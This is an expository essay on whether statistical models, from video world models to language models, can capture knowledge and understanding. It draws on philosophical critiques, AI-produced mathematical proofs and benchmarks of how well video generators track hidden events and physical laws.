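One of their three cases comes from Douglas Hofstadter, who imagined a computer built from dominoes. Each domino stands up again shortly after it falls, so signals can run along chains of dominoes, split, join and loop. With the right layout, the machine tests whether a number is prime. To test 641, someone lines up 641 dominoes as the input and tips the first. A wave of falling dominoes runs down a branch called the divisor stretch if the machine finds a divisor, and down another branch if it finds none.

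The real explanation for why a particular domino on the divisor stretch never falls is that 641 is prime. A world model that tracks every domino can correctly trace this back to the start, through one neighbour after another that never fell, but Gupta and Pruthi argue that no amount of tracking dominoes would reveal that 641 is prime.

Mathematical proofs raise a similar problem. A world model could treat each line of a proof as a state and check each step to the next line against the rules of logic. Henri Poincaré observed that most people also want to know why the steps come in this order before they say they understand a proof. Until they do, the steps seem "engendered by caprice". Gupta and Pruthi's example is Don Zagier's one-sentence proof that every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 is the sum of two squares.

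Zagier considers the solutions of x² + 4yz = p in positive whole numbers and pairs them off in two ways. One pairing leaves exactly one solution without a partner, so the number of solutions is odd. The other pairing swaps y and z. Since the number of solutions is odd, the swap must leave at least one unchanged. That solution has y = z, so p = x² + (2y)². For p = 13, the solutions (x, y, z) are (1, 1, 3), (1, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 1). The swap exchanges the first two and leaves the last unchanged, which gives 13 = 3² + 2².

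A patient reader can check all this without seeing why Zagier chose that equation, which step is the key one, or what the overall plan is. Jeremy Avigad, whose account of proofs Gupta and Pruthi use, counts the ability to see such things as part of understanding.

The remaining case is Karl Popper's example of Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the atom. In this model, electrons can circle the nucleus only on certain orbits, and the atom gives off light when an electron jumps inwards. A student can picture this vividly without knowing why Bohr proposed it. He proposed it because heated elements give off light at separate frequencies, whereas classical physics predicted a continuous spread. In his model, each frequency corresponds to the difference in energy between two orbits. Popper thought that a student who has never heard of the separate frequencies doesn't understand the theory as the solution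 to a problem.

### Whether primality can be a state

Gupta and Pruthi consider the obvious reply that a world model's states need not be limited to dominoes. "641 is prime" could be a state too, linked to the positions of the dominoes. They answer that this would save the framework but leave it without content. If anything can be a state, then no failure of understanding could count against the framework, because its defenders could always add another state. The account would also be circular, since it would explain understanding by putting it into the states beforehand.

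This argument works against a theorist who adds states after the fact, but much less well against a claim about a particular trained network. Suppose a network learns to predict, from the number of input dominoes, which branch will fall. Researchers can train a probe to tell whether the number is prime, and test it on numbers that neither the probe nor the network has seen. They can also alter the activity that the probe reads and see whether the predicted branch changes. Either test can fail, so the claim that this network has a state for primality has plenty of empirical content. Experiments may show that real networks rely on a patchwork of heuristics instead.

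Nor does anyone have to program the concept of primality into the network. Predicting the result by following every domino through every loop takes a vast number of steps. Dividing 641 by the nine primes below its square root, about 25.3, gives the same answer in far fewer, and a network's limited size favors the shorter method. That method also works for 643, and for a machine that uses marbles, where a memory of how these dominoes fell would be useless. If training keeps a state because it lets the network predict with less computation and handle new cases, nobody has put understanding in beforehand.

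The reply is weaker for Bohr's atom. Knowing which problem Bohr faced won't improve a prediction of what the electron does next, so training on atoms doesn't reward a network for encoding it. It would improve a prediction of what Bohr wrote to a colleague, or of how a physics student answers an exam question. The same goes for the reasons behind the order of a proof. Gupta and Pruthi have found a real limit, but it applies to models trained only on physical scenes. Training a statistical model on what people write about those scenes does reward it for encoding this kind of knowledge.

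They acknowledge picking cases where the gap is widest, and they allow that other views of understanding may suit world models better. Knowing that paint stays on a wall doesn't seem to require anything like a theory of primes. So their cases leave open whether a world model could have ordinary physical knowledge, but they do give supporters a good reason to specify which states they think the model has.

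### Whether statistics needs symbols

The complaint that statistical learning lacks structure is much older than today's world models. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn criticized connectionism, the attempt to explain the mind with neural networks, for treating learning as "basically a sort of statistical modeling". They thought that some learning is more like building a theory, where the learner frames a hypothesis and tests it against the evidence.

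Their main argument is about what they call systematicity. Anyone who can think that the red ball hit the green one can also think that the green ball hit the red one. This is to be expected if thoughts consist of symbols, because the two thoughts have the same parts in different positions. But a network that only registers how often things go together need not have this ability. If the red ball does the hitting in every recording, the network may link red firmly with hitting and have no way to represent the green ball hitting the red one.

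Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that engineers can build a symbol-processing machine out of a neural network, much as they build one out of transistors. But they argued that the symbols would then explain the thinking, and the network would only be the hardware. *Systematicity redux* describes the resulting dilemma for connectionism, which either can't explain systematic thought and so fails as a theory of the mind, or explains it by implementing a language of thought and so offers no alternative to one.

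Early neural networks gave both sides evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* describes a 1986 network by David Rumelhart and James McClelland that learned the past tenses of 460 English verbs. It generalised fairly well, and while learning it made childlike mistakes such as "broked". Steven Pinker and Alan Prince objected that it did badly on some new regular verbs, which simply add "-ed". Jeffrey Elman's 1991 network, trained on sentences with a vocabulary of 23 words, made verbs agree with distant subjects, even in sentences it hadn't seen. Gary Marcus argued that it couldn't do this with new words, and others replied that symbolic systems had the same problem.

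Rothschild (2026), in *The New Associationism*, argues that the success of deep learning has since vindicated the statistical approach. The core of deep learning is supervised learning, in which training brings a system's guesses closer to given targets. Rothschild is impressed by how many problems researchers have recast so that the data or the system itself supplies the targets, which makes the method less narrow than it would be if people had to supply them. In a text, the target is the next word. For a diffusion model, it is the noise added to a picture. A system that learns chess predicts how promising a position is, using its own later estimates as targets. World models also fit this pattern.

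In 2002 the philosopher Peter Carruthers wrote that there were "principled reasons" to think that neural networks would never explain structured thinking. Rothschild thinks this is no longer plausible, now that networks solve Olympiad mathematics problems.

Rothschild qualifies this vindication, noting that association alone didn't produce these systems. Image-recognition networks work because their designers make them process every small patch of a picture in the same way, and the transformer behind a language model also has a good deal of built-in structure. Training can also produce something quite unlike association. A language model working through a long problem looks more like a person reasoning than like Pavlov's dog. The method also has not yet solved some problems. Rothschild writes, without citing an experiment, that deep networks still don't recover Newton's laws from observations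 of systems that obey them.

How much of the original complaint survives depends on what "added structure" means. If it means that a designer has to write in the symbols and the rules, language models count against the complaint, because nobody wrote a grammar into them. If it means that a capable system must contain something better than a table of frequencies, supporters of statistical models can agree, because a model's fitted parameters can implement a rule, as they did in Freeborn's network for adding remainders. Fodor and Pylyshyn's point about hardware is a serious objection to connectionism as a rival theory of the mind, but it doesn't undermine the claim that a statistical model can encode knowledge. If a network acquires a language of thought through training, the network still encodes that language.

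A narrower doubt remains because training may fail to find the right structure for some kinds of knowledge. Freeborn had to supply the ellipse for the second Mars model, and Judea Pearl holds that knowledge of causes requires assumptions that observation alone can't supply. These are good reasons to examine case by case whether a kind of knowledge can be learned.

### The argument from complex systems

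Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, go much further and argue that human-level artificial intelligence is mathematically impossible. Their first premise is that human intelligence is a capability of a complex dynamic system, the brain and central nervous system. Their second is that nobody can model such systems mathematically in a way that lets them operate inside a computer. Simon (2023), reviewing the book, treats the second premise as crucial to the argument.

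The latest version of Landgrebe and Smith's argument, in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), depends on a property called ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. They borrow an example of a process that isn't ergodic. Each toss of a fair coin multiplies a gambler's money by either 1.5 or 0.6. Averaged over many gamblers, the money grows by 5 per cent per toss. But a win and a loss together multiply it by 0.9, so the typical gambler loses about 5 per cent per toss. If each gambler starts with £100, after 100 tosses the average is about £13,000, because a few gamblers win enormous sums, while the typical gambler has about 50 pence.

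Landgrebe and Smith argue that a machine learning model's low error on past data guarantees low error on later data only if both come from the same distribution. They hold that human life never meets this condition, because people and their surroundings keep producing situations that no sample of the past contains.

The gambling example is awkward for their argument. A statistical model with three numbers (the two multipliers and the probability of a win) describes the game completely, and anyone could estimate all three from a record of play. They reply that real complex systems lack the recurring patterns that make the game easy. That may be true, but then the argument depends on the missing patterns rather than on ergodicity. If each ball in a box keeps its own fixed share of its speed at every bounce, somewhere between 50 and 90 per cent, watching one ball forever won't reveal the average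 for the box, so the process isn't ergodic. But a model trained on many such balls could still watch a new one bounce once, work out its share and predict its later bounces.

A change of distribution doesn't always make a world model fail. The model has to learn p(next state | state, action), which can stay the same while the situations change. For example, a ball dropped from two metres follows the same rule as the balls in the training data, even if those all fell from under a metre. But Landgrebe and Smith are right that a network isn't guaranteed to learn the rule from low drops alone.

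They also concede more than their titles suggest. They agree that the approximation theorems show that representational capacity is "not the bottleneck", although they doubt that a mind corresponds to any stable function. They argue that nobody can get the equations for a complex system, but they don't say the system would be uncomputable if someone had them. To simulate a brain from physics, for example, one would need the starting state of roughly 10^26 particles, plus everything the brain exchanges energy and information with. So the supposed impossibility in principle is largely a claim about what people can learn from the data they can get, and evidence bears on that claim.

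Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, finds two meanings of "cannot" in the book's premises. Landgrebe and Smith might mean that no known mathematics can model complex systems, or that no mathematics ever could. Their conclusion depends on the stronger meaning, but most of their evidence supports the weaker. There is a proof that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop (the halting problem), but Landgrebe and Smith offer no such proof for their claim. They rule out new mathematics by appealing to the authority of Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg. Rapaport also notes that they come close to defining a complex system as one that nobody can model predictively. That definition would make the premise about modelling trivially true and leave open whether the mind is a complex system at all.

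A machine might be able to do what brains do even if nobody could model a brain in full. Landgrebe and Smith think this would take a software emulation of the human neurocognitive system. Rapaport answers that the machine can do the job in some other way, and imperfectly, as people do. To be worth having, a self-driving car needs to have fewer serious accidents than human drivers, but it doesn't need a mathematical guarantee of safety. People also act on very incomplete models of the world, and Rapaport suggests that leaving most of the world out makes it possible to act.

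In *Why machines do not understand*, a reply to another critic, Landgrebe and Smith (2023) compare a computer's emulation of the mind to a weather forecast, which only partially emulates the weather. The comparison is good, but it favours their opponents, because a good forecaster knows a lot about tomorrow's weather even though forecasts are imperfect and the atmosphere is among the most complex systems.

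Landgrebe and Smith are strict materialists, and they hold that the brain can respond well to unprecedented situations without preparation. So at least one physical system can do it. The difficulty of writing equations for a brain doesn't explain why a trained network couldn't do the same, because evolution produced brains without writing equations.

Landgrebe and Smith make one testable prediction, that machines will fail on token sequences absent from their training data. They attribute much of language models' apparent success to test questions that leaked into the training data. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, after finding that models from several companies could reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory. OpenAI also audited 138 problems that a strong model did not consistently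 solve, and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. Some tests rejected correct repairs, which would have made models look worse than they were.

Landgrebe and Smith accept that bad benchmarks don't prove their thesis. A better test would be a problem nobody had solved, since no solution could have leaked.

### Proofs that nobody had written

In autumn 2026 AI systems passed this test many times. On 23 November Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about the limits of computation that Leslie Valiant made in the late 1970s. OpenAI released another proof a few hours later. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains what the two proofs establish.

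The conjecture concerns two similar quantities, the determinant and the permanent. For a table of numbers with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a larger square table, each is a sum of products, one for every way of picking a single number from each row and column, and the determinant gives half of them a minus sign. A table with 20 rows has about 2.4 × 10^18 such products. Faster methods can compute the determinant with a modest number of additions and multiplications. Valiant conjectured that no such method exists for the permanent, and that the number of operations it requires grows faster than any fixed power of the number of rows.

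Anthropic's proof shows that the permanent takes at least about exp(c(log n)^(4/3)) operations, for some positive constant c. OpenAI's has 5/4 in place of 4/3. Either bound eventually exceeds any fixed power n^k, since n^k equals exp(k log n). Both proofs have versions for Lean, a program that checks each step mechanically, which Aaronson considers a much higher standard than journals normally demand. 张 (2026) reports in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, an article for the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, that an internal research version of Anthropic's model Claude found the company's proof, wrote the paper and translated the argument into Lean.

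Leaked answers can't explain this, because there weren't any. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that mathematics has fixed rules, and that they expect machines to fail in open-ended settings such as conversation. The distinction is fair, but their prediction about unfamiliar sequences of tokens still fails. They would also be conceding a lot, since research mathematics is one of the most demanding uses of human intelligence.

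The proofs are strong evidence for the learnability claim, at least for this skill. Systems that owe their abilities to fitting parameters to data did what experts had failed to do for over 40 years. The proofs also support expressibility, since training can't produce a model that no parameters could encode. Other results show that this wasn't luck. Aaronson mentions that Anthropic had recently proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis. He also describes a new algorithm for finding the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network, whose human authors credit the main ideas entirely to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Those who think that statistics needs symbols can point out that Lean is entirely a symbol system, but Lean checks proofs that someone or something else has to find first.

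Sufficiency is harder to judge. Poincaré's distinction matters in practice here, because experts can be sure that a theorem is true and still have to work out why. On 6 October, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, some with Lean certificates. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that apparently no human had yet understood more than a few of the proofs, if any. One of them settles the unique games conjecture, on which the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked for years.

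The system that found the proof may have understood it. Checking a proof doesn't require understanding, but finding one takes more than checking. At every point there are countless valid next steps, nearly all of them useless, and a prover has to pick the few that help. Doing so takes something close to the sense of purpose that Poincaré found missing from mere verification. Moshkovitz, who found the paper impossible to read without AI help, asked Astra what a central part of the construction was supposed to achieve. It gave her a reasonable statement by combining claims from all over the paper. This comes close to giving an overview of a proof, which is one of the abilities on Avigad's list. One exchange can't establish that the system understood the proof, but it is better evidence of understanding than a world model keeping the paint on a wall.

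None of this depended on video simulation. The problem involves no physical objects or motion, and the systems produced text and symbols rather than simulated scenes. Even if their training included pictures, the way a ball bounces has no bearing on how many multiplications a permanent requires. The proofs therefore support the claim that a statistical model can capture skill, but not the claim that predicting physical dynamics provides the foundation. They are slight evidence against the second claim, because they suggest that a system can reach the frontier of mathematics without that foundation.

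Supporters can make the more modest claim that predicting physical dynamics is the foundation of physical knowledge. That is more plausible, but the proofs neither support nor refute it. Hubert Dreyfus and Michael Polanyi, who held that much of human skill is hard to put into words or rules, could have accepted all these theorems and still doubted that a machine knows how to ride a bicycle.

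## Whether the models keep track of what is out of view

One way to test whether a video predictor knows anything about cats or bouncing balls is to let something happen out of view, like the ball's bounce behind the screen. This is more direct than a theorem about permanents, which can't show whether the predictor has such knowledge. A system that can only produce plausible next frames could show the ball reappearing almost anywhere, since a ball at the wrong height looks just as natural.

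A system could get this right by storing the ball's state and updating it at every step, whether or not the ball is in view, or by storing the last sighting and working out, when the ball returns, what must have happened since. Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core*, ask for the first, a state that "keeps evolving over time, decoupled from observation". That is stricter than supporters of the claim need. An astronomer who can calculate tonight's position of Mars knows how it moves, even if she hasn't looked at it for a year. But a system that just copies the last sighting, however good its pictures are, has no knowledge of the process.

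### From Genie 2 to Genie 4

In late 2024, generated worlds retained little of what left the player's view. That December, the programmer Simon Willison noted that players of Oasis, an imitation of the game Minecraft, found a completely new world after looking straight up at the sky or down at the ground. Genie 2, which appeared the same month, did better. Parker-Holder and colleagues reported that it could accurately redraw parts of a scene after they had left the view, though most of their examples lasted only 10 to 20 seconds.

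Eight months later, Parker-Holder and Fruchter showed a Genie 3 scene of a ruined Greek temple at the start of a session, after 20 seconds and after 40 seconds. The trees beside the temple stayed the same although they went in and out of view. Starling Lab (2026), an outside user, found a scene of the 1930s Dust Bowl spatially coherent for a slightly shorter time, "the first thirty seconds or so". It also points out that Genie 3 never generates the places a user doesn't visit or look at. If anything is happening in those places, it can only be happening in the network's internal state.

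Reports differ on how long Genie 4, from October 2026, can keep a world consistent. Gangwar gives up to two minutes, double the limit of Genie 3. 虎嗅网's *谷歌世界模型Genie 4似乎很强，但只能撑2分钟？* (2026), from the Chinese technology press, attributes the same figure to The Verge. But Google DeepMind's *Genie 4*, the official product page, lists "around a minute of continuous interaction" among the model's limitations. The lower figure is more reliable because it comes from the developer and describes what a user can do, so two minutes is at best an upper limit.

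According to 虎嗅网, the doubling is relative to the trial version of Genie 3, which TechSpot describes as running in one-minute bursts. Parker-Holder and Fruchter had given a figure of a few minutes for Genie 3 itself. Genie 4 adds sound, realism and live editing by text, but on these figures it doesn't clearly keep a world consistent for longer than Genie 3 did.

Google DeepMind also says that visual details and object permanence "can shift or drift over time". The drift becomes more noticeable in longer sessions, after several complex edits, or as the user moves around. The company shortened the demonstration clips, so they can't show how often this happens, but viewers still found examples. *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026) collects some from an online discussion: a second castle appears as the camera moves, a tower turns from square to round within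 about 11 seconds, and a motorcyclist acquires a helmet, although the prompt says the driver wears none.

People reported these cases because something had gone wrong, so the cases don't show how often the models fail. But they are failures of temporal consistency, the easiest of the three properties, in scenes where nothing should have changed.

### Gemini's part in Genie 4

Successes are harder to interpret in Genie 4 than in earlier versions, because the frame predictor no longer works alone. Google DeepMind says one Gemini model anchors the simulation in real-world appearance and behaviour, while others supply reasoning that helps keep it coherent and continuous. According to Gangwar, Gemini 3.8 Flash breaks the user's prompt into steps, receives the scene as Genie 4 generates it, and adjusts the remaining steps to keep events on course.

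虎嗅网 illustrates the purpose with a kitchen fire: if the stove catches fire, smoke should follow, then the sprinklers should come on and people should react. Suppose a viewer leaves as the fire starts and returns to find the sprinklers running. The frame predictor may have kept track of the fire, or Gemini may have had "sprinklers start" as the next step of its plan, so that Genie 4 only had to draw what a caption described. The second explanation is plausible because, in a robotics experiment on Google DeepMind's page, Gemini 4 Argon writes a detailed plan and Genie 4 receives the steps as text captions while it renders the scene.

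The combined system still consists of statistical models, so a correct kitchen would support the claim that such models can capture knowledge of kitchens. It would give much weaker support to the claim that predicting physical dynamics provides the foundation, since the part that kept track of the fire may have learned about fires mostly from text. Running the same scenes with and without Gemini's guidance would separate Gemini's contribution from that of frame prediction. For now, Genie 3 provides better evidence about frame prediction, even though Genie 4 is the better product. Genie 4's failures are easier to interpret than its successes, because they occurred despite Gemini's help.

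### The cat that should be on the bed

In June 2026 Lu and colleagues released WRBench, a test of whether events continue while the camera is turned away. In one case the starting image shows a cat on a bedroom floor, and the prompt says that the cat jumps onto the bed. The camera turns away and comes back, by which time the cat should be on the bed. Instead, the cat may move with the camera and never leave the picture. Or, when the camera returns, the cat may still be on the floor, appear somewhere unexpected, be missing, or be duplicated.

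One overall score would mix up a camera that never turned with a world that stopped, so the researchers diagnose each video in six steps:

1. If the model accepts an exact camera path, did the camera follow it?
2. If the model accepts only a request in words, did the camera turn as requested?
3. Are the images intact, without sudden cuts or collapsing shapes?
4. While the target is in view, is it in the right place and the right state?
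5. Did the target leave the view and come back clearly enough to judge?
6. If so, is it in the right place and the right state on its return?

They collected 9,600 videos from 23 video generators, none of them a Genie. The events come from 25 kinds of scene, each in four versions: the target moves, it changes without moving (someone folds a blanket, for instance), it does both, or it does neither. Only 2,073 videos, about 22 per cent, passed the fifth step and received a score on the sixth.

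From these, Lu and colleagues conclude that current systems treat the world as a tracking shot, in which a returning target resumes in the state where the camera left it. In one clip, a person should sit down during the camera's absence but is still standing by the screen when it returns. In another, a cup that should have been knocked over comes back upright. The scores for some of the models, on a scale from 0 to 1, look like this:

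| Model | Clips where the target left and returned | State while visible | State on return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gen3C | 73.0% | 0.558 | 0.640 |
| ReCamMaster | 58.5% | 0.535 | 0.616 |
| LiveWorld | 39.6% | 0.541 | 0.600 |
| HyDRA | 33.2% | 0.500 | 0.445 |
| Spatia | 25.8% | 0.541 | 0.586 |
| Wan-Fun 2.1, 14 billion parameters | 18.2% | 0.530 | 0.621 |
| Wan-Fun 2.1, 1.3 billion parameters | 13.8% | 0.513 | 0.657 |
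| Hailuo 2.3 | 6.3% | 0.759 | 0.642 |
| Kling v2.6 | 3.3% | 0.674 | 0.617 |

Hailuo and Kling produce the best visible events in the table, but they are almost never tested on tracking what is out of view, because they take camera instructions only in words and tend to keep the target in the frame. A person judging by eye would probably rank them first, even though their videos reveal the least about hidden states. Gen3C and ReCamMaster bring the target back into view much more often, but they work from a source video supplied by the testers, so some of what they get right when the target returns may come from that video.

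Models that draw visible events better also tend to handle unseen ones better. Across the 23 models in Lu and colleagues' study, the correlations between the visible scores and the scores on return range from 0.60 to 0.79. These results favor supporters more than Lu and colleagues' description does, since they call correctness on return a distinct ability that visible quality predicts only weakly.

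The result on scale also needs to be read carefully. As the Wan-Fun 2.1 model grows from 1.3 to 14 billion parameters, its score for the target's state on return falls from 0.66 to 0.62. But the larger model brought the target back more often, so the two averages cover different clips, and the additional ones may have been harder. Each average also seems to rest on fewer than a hundred clips. A second pair of models in the family shows a smaller fall, from 0.664 to 0.649. These results are fair evidence that increasing the size of a model of this kind isn't enough to make it keep track of what is out of view, but only weak evidence that it makes the model worse at this.

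### What the automatic scores can miss

A vision-language model, Qwen-3.5-9B, does the scoring. It receives the video along with yes-or-no questions about what should and shouldn't be there, and the score is the average probability it assigns to the correct answers. Another model first checks whether the return is clear enough to judge.

Lu and colleagues checked the automatic scores against 2,547 human verdicts, each comparing two videos on a single dimension. On the target's state after it came back into view, the annotators agreed closely with one another (0.937, where 1 is perfect agreement). Their preferences had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the automatic scores over 136 pairs, and the scores ranked the pair the other way in only eight cases. For the state of visible targets, the correlation was 0.48.

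So the scores are a reasonable guide to which of two videos is better, but they don't measure how often a model is right. A score of 0.62 doesn't mean that the cat was on the bed in 62 per cent of the videos, and a flawless video might score well under 1. Scoring real footage of the same events would show what a flawless video would get.

The results show strong signs of this problem. Targets that neither moved nor changed scored only 0.618 for their state on return, although copying the last sighting would have been correct. Targets that changed in place scored 0.547, and targets that moved scored 0.668. Most of the gap between these scores and 1 therefore can't come from a failure to advance hidden events. The most direct evidence about hidden change is that targets that changed in place scored about 0.07 lower than those that stayed the same. If worlds simply froze whenever the camera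 turned away, moving targets should have scored lower than unchanging ones, but they scored higher.

For 14 of the 23 models, the target's state scored higher after its return than while it was in view. The comparison is rough because the two averages cover different videos and questions, but it suggests that many of these models have trouble with events even in full view. If a person who should have sat down is still standing when the camera returns, the model may have paused the action while it was out of view, or the action may never have begun.

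Two other gaps in the measurements make the models look better than they are. If a cat disappears for good, the model's return rate falls, but the disappearance doesn't count against the model on the sixth step. Questions about how an event ended are too coarse to detect that a ball reappeared at slightly the wrong height.

The individual clips clearly show that these failures happen, and none of the well-tested models looks reliable. The stronger conclusion, that the models resume events where they left them, is supported more by the clips than by the averages, and several of the clips show something else, such as beds melting into each other or people being duplicated.

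### Starting an event and continuing it

*WorldMemBench* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) separates whether an event starts from whether it continues, which WRBench combines. The test has 260 cases. In 200 static cases, the camera turns away from a person, object or place and comes back, sometimes two or three times. The researchers compare every return with the same opening images, so a face that changes a little each time can't pass just because it resembles its previous version. The other 60 cases are dynamic, and each specifies a starting state, an action and the state that should follow.

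HY-WorldPlay ranked first among the nine models tested on all seven measures of static memory, but it started only 31.7 per cent of the prescribed events (about 19 of 60). An event that never starts can't continue out of view, so much of the apparent freezing may occur because models often fail to start events.

Other tests have had similar results. STEVO-Bench, which Ma, Liufu and Gkioxari published in March 2026, tests whether models continue natural processes when something interrupts the view. Zhou and colleagues cite it and another test, MBench, for the finding that models with strong spatial consistency tend to keep scenes static.

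This makes consistency harder to interpret. A model that froze everything out of view would still get the painted wall and the trees by the temple right. A fair demonstration would put something that changes over time, such as a burning candle, next to the wall, then turn the view away and check how much of the candle is left when the view returns.

Zhou and colleagues also found that memory gets worse as the camera returns repeatedly. The decline remained when they counted only the returns where the camera actually reached the right position. When the camera turned left and right and then up and down, one measure of how well the surroundings were preserved dropped by a further 0.152. Neither the number of returns nor their direction should make much difference to a system that stored the layout of a room. This is clearer evidence against a lasting internal scene than anything in WRBench,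 because it doesn't depend on whether an event started.

This test's automatic scores match human judgments about as well as WRBench's do. On six of the static measures, they agreed with people on between 78.5 and 92.5 per cent of pairs, and the rank correlation for the overall dynamic score was 0.732.

### Whether better memory would fix it

Supporters can reply that these failures come from the design of the model's memory. A network that sees only a short window of past frames will forget what earlier frames contained, but this doesn't show that it learned nothing about rooms or cats. In partial support of this reply, Zhou and colleagues kept a model and its settings fixed and changed only which past frames it could use. The model did better on most memory measures, and ran faster, with a mixture of recent frames and older frames relevant to the current view than with the whole history.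 Some of the forgetting therefore comes from poor retrieval, which engineers can fix without retraining the model.

Spatia, one of the systems in the table, uses a more elaborate memory. It estimates where the camera is, removes anything that moves, and adds the remaining surfaces to a three-dimensional cloud of points. When the camera turns back to a place, the generator uses the stored points as a record of what was there. The painted wall can therefore stay in memory long after the frames that showed it have dropped out of the window, but the cat can't, because Spatia removes moving objects before it saves the room.

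The scores fit this picture. When targets come back into view, Spatia gets 0.633 for those that moved and 0.512 for those that changed in place. Gen3C, which builds a three-dimensional record from its source video, gets 0.711 and 0.559, the widest gap among the systems that Lu and colleagues compare on this point. A record of where the surfaces were does not include changes that happened afterward.

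HyDRA is also designed to remember moving subjects. It compresses past frames into memory tokens and retrieves the ones relevant to the new view. Its designers trained it on 59,000 clips from a game engine, with subjects that leave the frame and come back. In WRBench it followed the requested camera path more precisely than any other model, but it scored lowest on the target's state when the target came back into view. In one clip, a backyard turned into a city plaza with skyscrapers. Lu and colleagues blame the training clips, which contain only 17 scenes and 49 subjects. If they are right, this is an out-of-distribution failure, and it is weak evidence of what the same memory could do after training on more varied footage.

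LiveWorld comes closest to what Lu and colleagues want. A vision-language model registers subjects that have gone out of sight, and the video model then simulates them until the camera returns. When the developers removed this component, the foreground deteriorated badly while the background stayed intact. LiveWorld still isn't reliable. Its average score for the target's state on return was 0.600, and Lu and colleagues report scores as low as 0.31 to 0.40 on changes in place. In one clip, a seated person came back as two crouching figures.

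The added memories can correct the appearance and layout of things that don't change, but none of the systems in these tests reliably tracks events that happen out of view. This doesn't prove that a learned model can't do it. All 23 systems in WRBench are video generators, and other world models have a more natural place to represent hidden events. Dreamer, for instance, updates its recurrent state at every step, with or without a new image, though this doesn't guarantee that the state contains the right information.

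If engineers can fix a model's tracking only by writing in a list of hidden objects and a rule for simulating each one, the sceptics who say that statistical learning needs added structure will have a good case. Supporters of the statistical view will have an even stronger case if a network learns to do the same from suitable footage.

So far, training has done little to reward networks for keeping track of what is out of view. Lu and colleagues found no publicly documented training objective that rewards a model for getting an unseen outcome right. They suggest training first on long sequences, so that the model learns persistence, and then on shorter ones with precise camera movements, though they haven't tried this. The compression argument suggests a similar explanation, because when the camera mostly follows the action, the next frame seldom depends on what happened elsewhere. The failures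 show that ordinary video training has not taught these models to track what is unseen, but they are much weaker evidence that no obtainable data could.

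## Whether the models learn physical laws

Losing track of hidden events is partly a memory problem, but a model can also get visible events wrong. If gravity is rounded to 10 metres per second squared, a ball dropped from 45 centimetres has fallen 5, 20 and 45 centimetres after one, two and three tenths of a second. The ratio is 1:4:9 because distance grows with the square of time. Suppose a video generator instead shows the ball falling at a steady 1.5 metres per second. At the same times, it has fallen 15, 30 and 45 centimetres, a ratio of 1:2:3. This second ball breaks the law of falling bodies because it never speeds up. But both balls start and land at the same moments, keep their shape and colour, and move without a jump, so a viewer who checks only for temporal consistency has no reason to prefer one to the other.

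The ratio is a convenient test because it doesn't depend on scale or the strength of gravity, so a ball dropped on the Moon also gives 1:4:9. A researcher can measure distance in pixels and time in frames without knowing how big the ball is meant to be or whether the clip is in slow motion.

### Measuring 40 physical relationships

*World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) contains 40 tests of this kind, covering motion, pendulums, light, liquids, melting, electricity and magnetism, sand and surface tension. Each test has an opening picture and a prompt describing how the experiment should go. Eight video models each generated four videos per test, 1,280 in all. Software tracked the objects in each video and compared the measurements with the relationship that should hold.

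Each video receives two scores from 0 to 100. A vision-language model gives the consistency score, C, for whether objects persist and whether the required event is there to be seen. The measurements give the physical score, P. If C is at least 80, the composite score is

S = 0.15C + 0.85P

and if C is below 80, only the first term counts. A video with perfect consistency and no correct physics (C = 100, P = 0) therefore scores 15. Four of the models averaged exactly that on a task in which two charged balls on strings should push each other apart. The threshold also produces a large jump. A video with perfect physics gets 97 if its consistency score is 80, but less than 12 if it is 79.

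For free fall, the software measures how far the ball drops in each of three equal intervals. The correct ratio is 1:3:5, because the total drop grows as 0, 1, 4, 9, while the steadily sinking ball gives 1:1:1. The score is 1/(1 + e/0.1), where e is the typical relative error, so an error of 10 per cent halves it. The steady ball has an error of about 74 per cent and scores 12 out of 100. A second measure checks whether the speed rises by equal steps, and a ball at constant speed automatically fails it. If failing means zero, the steady ball's physical score is 6 and its composite score is about 20.

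The eight models averaged 13.9 for physics on this task and 26.6 overall, although every video passed the consistency threshold. The scoring is strict, and many balls with errors too small to notice would get only 50. Even so, the average on this task is much closer to the score of a ball that doesn't accelerate than to that of a ball that falls correctly.

Results on other tasks vary widely:

| Task | Average composite, eight models | Best composite |
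|---|---|---|
| Liquid levels in connected vessels | 96.5 | 99.0 |
| Slopes of two sand piles | 85.5 | 99.1 |
| Charged balls pushing apart | 35.2 | 98.3 |
| Light reflecting from a mirror | 33.7 | 96.2 |
| Free fall | 26.6 | 34.5 |
| Ball thrown at 45 degrees | 17.7 | 39.0 |
| Collision of two equal balls | 15.2 | 26.1 |
| Melting ice with a stone inside | 3.5 | 15.0 |

The models did best where a scene settles into a stable arrangement and worst where quantities must stay consistent with each other through a movement or a series of events. In the last task, the water level should fall, because the floating stone displaces its weight in water and the sunken stone displaces only its volume. All eight models got zero for physics. The software also gives zero when it can't make out the required change, so we can't conclude that all eight made the water rise. In many of the videos the experiment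 evidently never reached that change, since the average consistency score was only 23.

The best model overall, ByteDance's Seedance 2.5, scored 57.76. It averaged 98 on consistency and 51 on the physical score. Its videos were nearly always coherent enough to measure, but the physics measured in them was often wrong.

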